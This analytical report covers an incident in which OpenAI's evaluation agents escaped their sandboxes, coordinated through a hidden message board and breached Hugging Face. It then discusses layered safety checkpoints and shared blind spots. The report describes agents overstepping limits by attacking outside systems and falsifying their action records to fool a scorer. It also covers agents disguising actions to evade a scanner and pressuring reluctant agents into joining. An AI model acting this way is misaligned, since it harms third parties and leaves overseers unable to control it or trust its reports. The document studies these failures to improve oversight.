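OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 with limited access, after it showed the government what the model could do and the government asked for a restricted start. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved customers one by one. Fortune (2026) connects the arrangement with an executive order of 2 June that told agencies to design a process for vetting models before release, but that process did not exist yet.

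The concern was Sol's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, which OpenAI had measured before release. Sol had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but had not produced a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold. Neither OpenAI nor the government announced a newly discovered flaw in Sol.

OpenAI used the preview to check whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their work. Outside experts continued to attack the safeguards, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests. OpenAI then scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

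A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying companies need no permission and decide themselves when to release a model. OpenAI had agreed to the preview as a temporary step but did not want such government access lists to become normal, because they also keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

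## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, stage by stage

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a capability evaluation to measure how well its models could attack software, so that it would know what safeguards they needed. During the evaluation, hundreds of AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. No customer was involved, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

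CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Staff noticed parts of it in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but OpenAI either let the work continue or soon restarted it.

### The test and the two models

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from getting help with attacks, because the filters would have hidden the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, although they all used one shared internal service.

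OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies two models. One was an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. Only a few staff used it. The other was Sol. OpenAI put Sol's public version, which had filters, on general release on 9 July, while the test was running.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the internal model and 5% to Sol.

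### Warnings in May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, attacked the shared service without success, and left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another run used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

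By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from environments that OpenAI had closed off. An internal team noticed this and the message board around that time. OpenAI does not say what the team did with the information, but the leaders who handled the next serious incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Also on 26 May, agents in other research found Hugging Face login tokens that people had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack, but agents were already using other people's credentials on an outside company's site more than six weeks before it.

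Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the message board was still in use on 11 June, when OpenAI began training the persistent model. That model, which later led the attack, therefore began training when agents could already exchange forbidden messages.

On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

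The response to this warning is the hardest to excuse, because the tool raised an alert and people found the right evaluation and understood much of what the agents were doing. They still missed the most serious part, which was that the agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before. OpenAI did not discover this for another eight days.

### The outage and the restart

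Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the shared service. Responders investigated the next day, found the unauthorised administrator access and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's maker. The rebuilt service started without the old messages.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The steps OpenAI lists before the restart all repaired the service and its credentials, and none tested how the agents would behave. The agents had been looking for ways around their limits since May, and the repairs did not address this behaviour. The same repairs would have been reasonable protection against an outside attacker with one way in.

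Researchers then launched ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to work for days. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used some of these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get further inside. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords for other Hugging Face systems and a limited amount of internal data. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

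About 1,200 agents used the new message board by 13 July, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service, which OpenAI has not named, were also affected.

Hugging Face detected the attack largely with its own AI tools and shut the agents out on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible. It found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with its public models or datasets.

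OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials in its research environment. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face attack. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Much of this damage happened after the alert, because responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

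While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. From this, OpenAI realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It announced its role on 21 July.

By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the internal model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more snapshot. It also paused some training and greatly extended its monitoring.

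### What OpenAI was watching

OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on staff use and frontier training runs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

| Stage | What OpenAI was watching | What it was not watching |
|---|---|---|
| Training, May and June | Written reasoning in many frontier training runs | Every run in which a model used tools |
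| Cyber evaluations, June | Network activity in the research environment | The agents' written reasoning |
| Repair and restart, 5–7 July | The shared service, its accounts and its settings | Whether the agents would look for another way out |
| Break-in, 8–13 July | Network limits and security alerts on its own systems | The agents' reasoning and what they did on other companies' systems |
| Discovery, 16–20 July | Use of credentials inside OpenAI | Any link to Hugging Face, until staff compared credentials |

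All the automated alerts that OpenAI describes from before 20 July were triggered by suspicious traffic, a crash or strange use of credentials on its own machines. An attack on someone else's machines could therefore go unnoticed as long as it caused no trouble on OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to learn of the breach.

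The missing evidence would have been easy to interpret. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised, so a monitor would not have had to infer their intentions from network traffic.

OpenAI's pre-release checks could not fill this gap. A model that never leaves research has no launch date, so nobody has to review its behaviour for a final round of tests or a system card. Sol went through those checks, but they covered the product customers would use, and the Sol agents in ExploitGym ran without that product's filters.

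### Why the agents attacked

Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Many of the tasks that were never solved were probably impossible, though some may not have been. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be completed using the intended flaw. That is higher than the 22% that were never solved, perhaps because OpenAI counted any correct flag, even if the model had found it another way.

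The agents needed help because the tasks were difficult, but that doesn't explain why they went so far to get it. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. OpenAI did this to measure the most the models could do, but it also gave them more time to try forbidden methods.

Training had made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It also found rare cases of agents working together through unofficial channels during training. OpenAI believes the agents had picked up this habit in exercises that rewarded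 teamwork.

Messages from other agents then overcame some agents' reluctance. One agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as permission. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

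#### Answers or a way to hide cheating

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation after Hugging Face published its own analysis. Adrien Carreira, who worked on that analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

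OpenAI's test checked only the flag and did not include the scorer the agents were worried about. They could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks, so the attack did not raise their scores.

This explanation is better supported than the first one, because it comes from the agents' messages and reasoning, and OpenAI's August article describes the same mistaken belief. The technical report OpenAI published the same day still emphasises the search for solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping answers off the internet would help against agents that are looking for answers but would do little against agents that already have the answers and want to hide how they got them.

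The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some false entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments. In the reasoning they saw, the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, never people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but false entries could still mislead people investigating an incident, who rely on the same records.

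#### How independent the investigation was

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which is much more than outsiders normally see.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. It could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators say that it removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used, and that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include the warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response or the effectiveness of its safeguards.

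There was far too much material for three people to read, so they analysed it using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught Sol making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for messages and agents are more reliable than their accounts of individual agents' motives, which depend more on Sol's summaries.

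Forlini criticises OpenAI for not publishing the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap, reporting that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Vague instructions were probably not the main problem, then. The warning may even have encouraged the agents to hide their cheating by giving them reason to think someone would check.

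### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI claims, based on tests it ran after the incident, that its July production safeguards would have prevented it. Its technical report describes some of those tests as preliminary. The table also includes OpenAI's result for its newer monitoring system, which was not one of those safeguards.

| Safeguard | Result in OpenAI's later tests | Main limitation |
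|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyber misuse | They would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe | They would also have interfered with the test itself |
| The product's system prompt and surrounding software | Attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | OpenAI built this test after the incident |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, but some may not use it |
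| Monitoring of written reasoning, as of August | It would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in | OpenAI expanded this system after the incident |

These results make it fairly credible that a customer using the ordinary product could not have caused the same incident by accident, because several safeguards would have had to fail and each did well in its own test. But the results don't establish that the safeguards would have prevented the incident, since most show only that a safeguard would have flagged something. A flag prevents harm only if a person or a program then stops the agent, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff let the run continue despite having a flag.

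Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough at this scale. If it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. The attack might have failed with so few agents sharing discoveries, but a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

The larger problem is that the claim concerns a different stage, since these safeguards were off during the evaluation. OpenAI could not have turned them all on and still measured how well the model could hack, because a filter that blocks hacking would have made the test a measure of the filter.

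A capability evaluation needs protections that leave the model's ability intact. Monitoring does this because a program can read an agent's reasoning without interfering with its work. OpenAI could have run such monitors on ExploitGym in July and still obtained a valid score, so the result for the August monitoring system is the most useful one in the table. More than a day's notice would have given staff time to stop the agents, if they had taken the page more seriously than the June alert.

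#### The test with decoy targets

OpenAI's simulated test without production safeguards comes closer to the conditions of the incident. It used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoys among the surrounding security systems. Safeguards could observe the model but not stop it. Sol pursued forbidden targets in 56% of the trials, and Astra in none.

Sol's result suggests that the July behaviour was not a one-off. Sol, which OpenAI had already released, went after forbidden targets more often than not when given a very hard task and no production safeguards, even without many other agents encouraging it. The internal model might have done worse, but OpenAI has given no result for it.

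Astra's result is encouraging but harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of trials. If there were 100, a model that makes an attempt in 1% of trials would still have had about a 37% chance of making none. At that rate, about 200 of 20,000 agents would attack. Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation.

The result also applies to only one version of the model. Astra did not take part in the Hugging Face attack, but on 19 July another internal model from the same family used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. OpenAI says this model had different post-training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Astra's good score therefore doesn't show that other models in the family, including those OpenAI keeps for research, would behave as well.

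### Bad luck or a pattern

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Critics reply that these conditions were connected, because the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help, and they kept looking until they found each other.

The critics have the better argument. OpenAI trains its models to be persistent because customers want them to finish long tasks, and it admits that ensuring every task in a large training run can be solved as intended is hard. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests before deployment. The scale of the cooperation between agents seems to have been the only exceptional part.

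OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how much blame it accepts for the missed warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its article from the same day it wrote "should". The stronger word is justified because, by 27 June, the company had seen agents reach the internet, communicate without permission and move through its network, and any one of these would have been a good reason to stop the evaluation and tell senior staff. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must report and who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call team had no clear rule to follow.

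Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached its Critical cyber threshold. That threshold covers new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, and OpenAI says the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments" with nobody directing them. However, hundreds of agents worked together and began with passwords that people had left online, so the attack does not show what one copy of the model could do alone. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, so it had evidently not placed the internal model there. OpenAI's technical report does not discuss whether the internal model reached the threshold.

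The incident also exposed a gap in the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market. OpenAI never put the internal model on the market. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents.

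Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that it would also require them to report certain serious events, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the incident. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

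## Where one checkpoint relies on another

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. The model escaped during an evaluation meant to measure such capabilities, so OpenAI had decided how closely to monitor it before having the results that decision depended on.

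No company can ask every question at every checkpoint, so some reliance is unavoidable. Suppose Larch's training team notices that Larch sometimes claims to have run tests it skipped, and leaves the problem to the team that will evaluate Larch before release. This is sound if four conditions hold:

- The release team looks for the same problem. Testing whether Larch helps hackers won't show whether it lies about its work.
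- The team can see the problem. If Larch lies only on tasks that take two days, one-hour tests will miss it.
- The team can act before the harm occurs. It can protect customers, but not engineers who are already relying on Larch's reports.
- The team knows that the question is now its responsibility. Otherwise it may assume that the training team solved the problem.

A later checkpoint can also rely on an earlier one, as when the staff who monitor a product trust a decision made before its release. The conditions then apply to the earlier work, which must have covered the problem, used evidence that could reveal it, and come early enough to be useful. The people who did it must also have known that others would depend on it.

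Comparisons of company policies can't show whether these conditions hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. This shows what companies promise, but not whether a question one team sent to the next ever arrived. In another comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

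### Training relies on release tests

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misuse during development only for Critical models, so the people training a High model can mostly rely on the checks before release to address misuse.

Earlier checkpoints can reasonably rely on the release team to check for misuse by customers. The team tests for it directly on a nearly finished model and can act before any customer gets access. The handover is also clear, because the framework requires a report on the safeguards and names the committee that reviews it.

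Developers cannot safely rely on the release review to catch harm the model does by itself, because a model that breaks out of its training environment does so before the release team sees it. To address this danger, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Early warnings can make the handover safer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for one cyber capability level without reaching the level itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections, so safeguards staff could start before the protections were needed.

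### Internal use relies on the model not being public

The idea that staff can use a less protected model because the public can't reach it is an inference from the frameworks' rules, and the frameworks don't state it themselves. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external users, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reads OpenAI's misuse rules for High models the same way. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows only that Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models.

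Relying on the release tests is reasonable for weapons risks, but not for harm the model does while working for an honest engineer. The tests come too late to prevent that harm, and they may use different settings from the ones staff use.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said in September that models inside AI companies have not necessarily had much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how the companies actually used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name one. Anthropic gave a specific example in July. It said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on the public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

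OpenAI now relies less on the fact that an unreleased model has no customers. According to 日本時事新聞, it applies the same misuse filters to staff as to the public, monitors all internal use of frontier models, and generally requires staff who use Codex to have a second model review risky actions. Before a release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. This gives the release team evidence from real work that its own tests might not produce.

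### Release relies on monitoring

After its experience with the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It concluded that tests before deployment must come with close monitoring and the ability to pause the model or return to an earlier version.

Monitoring is a good way to find problems that are individually small and easy to reverse. Suppose Larch's developer notices a new fault only after 50 cases. If the fault is a wrong refund, the developer can correct the 50 payments. But if Larch has given 50 people working instructions for a biological weapon, banning them won't take the instructions back. The release team can therefore leave refund errors to monitoring, but it needs strong evidence about weapons instructions before launch.

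The monitoring team also must be able to see what customers do. Anthropic acknowledges in the February report that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about how it uses them itself. If the release decision assumes that the team will notice a certain kind of misuse, someone should first check that it keeps the data needed to do so.

Later checkpoints can also help earlier ones. OpenAI built tests from earlier failures and found that improving the long-running model on them made it behave more safely in later use. OpenAI gives no figures for this improvement, but it is still a good reason to send what monitors find back to the people who write the tests.

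### Monitoring relies on the threat list

Much of what monitors look for comes from threats the company identified before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's investigators look for users connected with cyberattacks, biological weapons, unauthorised distillation or a model's own misbehaviour. Anthropic's Risk Report concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The Future of Life Institute describes xAI's filters for biological and chemical weapons as narrow and focused on particular topics.

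These sources show what the companies prioritize. We infer that a threat missing from the list gets less attention, but the companies do look for some other harms. Anthropic, for example, says its usage policy and other safety work cover risks outside the report.

If the list omits a problem, good monitoring may not make up for the omission. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update collected plenty of data, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

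The company's view of a listed threat also affects how many protections it builds. In February, Anthropic's main protections against known chemical and biological weapons included classifiers, bug bounties, vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and security for the weights. For new weapons, its summary listed only continued monitoring of the models' capabilities. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help anyone make such weapons, but called the risk "low" with "substantial uncertainty". The classifiers for known weapons would probably also block some requests about new ones. But if the capability judgement was wrong, Anthropic would have been relying on fewer protections designed for that threat.

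OpenAI's first framework included a category for "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this, saying the category never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. That is fair, since nobody can build a filter for a threat they can't describe. However, staff can read a random sample of conversations without looking for a particular threat. This could reveal a common problem missing from the list, but would probably miss a rare one.

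A company can also update the list after release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows for this by stating that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment and may draw on monitoring. But this wording does not commit the company to a date or specify when the monitoring team should report something new.

### Updates rely on the original approval

Anthropic's February report shows how much the assessment of a new model can depend on those of older ones. One appendix treats Opus 4.6's continuity with past models as evidence against the kind of deception that would undermine evaluations, and as a reason to trust automated tools for evaluation and monitoring.

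The argument is reasonable if the models are similar in the relevant ways. But any blind spot in the tools carries over to each new model that relies on them.

When a released model is updated, the main question is whether the original reviewers could have seen the problem. Suppose they approved Larch when it forgot each conversation after it ended, and its developer later adds memory. The original tests, however careful, could not show whether Larch would pursue a harmful plan over several weeks. Reviewers can list the changes that would invalidate their conclusion, much as Anthropic set conditions for applying its Opus 4 assessment to later models.

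OpenAI and Google can both reopen an approval. OpenAI has promised to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Google may update its safety cases and protections if monitoring shows a need. The updates therefore also depend on monitoring.

One omission can affect several checkpoints, even if each team follows its instructions correctly. If a threat is missing from the list of threats, monitors don't look for it and find no new evidence, so the original approval stands and the next update relies on it.

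A safety case for the model's whole life could show this dependence by listing the claims that rely on work another team has yet to do. In September, OpenAI described safety cases for training as an aspiration. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

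Suppose three checkpoints each catch 90% of problems. If they fail independently, the share of problems that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of problems are invisible to all three checkpoints, while each checkpoint still catches 90% of problems overall. Each must then miss about 5.3% of the visible problems. Visible problems that escape all three make up only about 0.01% of all problems, but the invisible 5% also get through, so about 5% escape in total, 50 times as many as before.

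Let *m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*) and *m*₃(*x*) be the chances that each checkpoint misses a particular problem *x*. If the outcome at one checkpoint doesn't otherwise affect the next, the share that all three miss is the average of the product of these miss rates over all problems:

P(all three miss) = E[*m*₁(*X*) × *m*₂(*X*) × *m*₃(*X*)]

Multiplying the checkpoints' average miss rates can greatly underestimate the share of problems that get past all of them if the same problems are hard for every checkpoint to catch. The calculation is correct if every problem is equally hard to catch.

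The table shows how many of 10,000 problems would get through. The numbers are illustrative, and each checkpoint catches 90% of problems in every case.

| Number of checkpoints | No shared blind spot | 1% invisible to all | 5% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 182 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 500 |

A company that measures each checkpoint separately would get the same 90% in all three columns. To find out which column applies to it, the company has to run the same problems through every checkpoint and count how many get past all of them.

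A checkpoint's score can also be a misleading measure of what it adds. In the last column, the first two checkpoints miss 526 problems. The third catches only about 25 of these, or about 5%, even though it catches 90% of problems in a separate test.

A weaker but different check may be more useful. Suppose the developer replaces the third checkpoint with one that catches only half of all problems, including half of those the other two cannot detect. Then 263 problems would get through instead of 501.

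### The experiment with 27 programs

Engineers studied the same issue decades ago, when they tried to make software more reliable by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write *N* programs to the same specification. The computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. With three programs, one can be wrong without affecting the result. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, dates it to 1978.

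The method works best if programs written by different people fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment.

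The researchers then ran every program on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. The students' programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed.

But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have. At the same individual failure rates, independent programs would have produced about 126 cases in which exactly two failed, and most likely none in which three or more did. The experiment produced 551 cases with exactly two failures and 704 with three or more, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

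The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. Three points on a line form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

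Copying and a shared education don't seem to explain the result, because programs from both universities had the same faults. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

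The statistical model of Eckhardt and Lee, from 1985, explains how independent work can lead to shared failures. It gives each input a difficulty θ, the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. If two programmers work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the average is:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what the joint failure rate would be if programs failed independently. The variance adds to it whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. The average program fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often.

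*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware parts can wear out independently, so a spare part adds a lot of protection. How much protection a spare program adds depends on whether its design faults show up at different times from those in the original program.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the 1986 experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that some critics had misdescribed their work. They said they had found that, for this application, the method could be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicted, and had never concluded that it was useless. They acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs.

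### How far this applies to AI checks

In some ways, AI checkpoints should do better than the 27 programs. N-version programming needs most of the programs to be right, but a single checkpoint can stop a release if the company acts on its result. Checkpoints can also use very different evidence from one another, while all the programmers worked from one specification.

After an automated scanner blocked one of its actions, OpenAI's long-running model disguised the action so that the scanner would not recognise it. Its written reasoning described the disguise. A second scanner of the same kind might also have missed the disguised action, but a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught it.

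OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges that each method falls short in some way, so it matters whether they fall short on the same problems.

In other ways, checking AI is harder. The radar data in the experiment was random, but an attacker deliberately looks for requests that every safeguard misses. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that a future model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that it takes none during testing. More behaviour tests of the same kind would then add little, even if different teams ran them.

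Using AI systems as checkers can create another shared blind spot. *Reliability via N-version programming?* observes that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. Larch's developer could also cheaply run 100 copies of a monitor. This would reduce random errors, but if the monitor did not learn to recognise a certain attack in training, all 100 copies would probably miss it.

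*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques by which of seven types of failure they share. It argues that combining techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. Such a comparison can identify possible blind spots, but it doesn't measure how often a company's actual checks fail together.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring ways to estimate the remaining risk based on how well safeguards work together.

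It may be impossible to prove that joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 problems get past all of Larch's checkpoints, its developer would need to try about 3,000 realistic problems and catch every one.

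### Do more layers make each one weaker?

Layered safeguards are useful because any one of them can fail. OpenAI's November account describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that staff can respond. If one fails, the others are supposed to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone.

In September 2026, the monitoring system caught an agent in training that had used a faulty network setting to reach an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models remained paused until 1 October while the company investigated. OpenAI then blocked that route in two independent layers.

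OpenAI has also made its emergency stop less dependent on individual researchers. A central system stops a research model's output at the servers that run it, so the stop works even if a researcher forgot to include one in a program. If the central system goes down, frontier models in research also stop producing output.

Critics of layering worry that each team will become less strict because it expects the others to catch its mistakes. Knight and Leveson found the same reasoning among supporters of redundant software. Some argued that each version could be less reliable if several versions voted on the answer, and that the savings on testing would help pay for the extra versions. One suggestion was that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order, without elaborate development procedures.

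If the checks are independent, a company can let each team rely somewhat on the others. Suppose three relaxed teams each catch 80% of problems, while one careful team would catch 95%. Together, the relaxed teams miss only 0.8%, compared with 5% for the careful team. But if no team can detect 5% of the problems, and each team's catch rate stays the same, the relaxed teams together miss about 5.4%, slightly more than the careful team's 5%.

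When teams check less because they rely on each other, more problems get through if they all skip the same work. Tests of tasks that last several days are expensive, so each team has a reason to leave them to another. If 10% of problems appear only in such tasks and nobody runs the tests, at least 10% of problems will get through, no matter how many teams there are.

OpenAI's framework would allow a similar mistake. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can address each known route to severe harm from a misaligned model with "one or more" of several arguments. A single argument could therefore be enough, and the framework sets no minimum for how strong it has to be. OpenAI may still use more than one in practice.

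Adding checks also produces more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly stops 5% of acceptable models, and the errors are independent, together they stop about 14%, which gives a company a good reason to loosen them. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards for long tasks deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. It says it is trying to do this without weakening the safeguards, which it can verify only by continuing to test whether they catch real problems.

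The evidence that layers of checks make teams careless is weaker than the evidence that checks share blind spots. Knight and Leveson described proposals to accept lower standards, but their experiment did not measure whether programmers became less careful. The AI incidents don't isolate this effect either. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face had a simpler explanation, which is that the company had underestimated the model.

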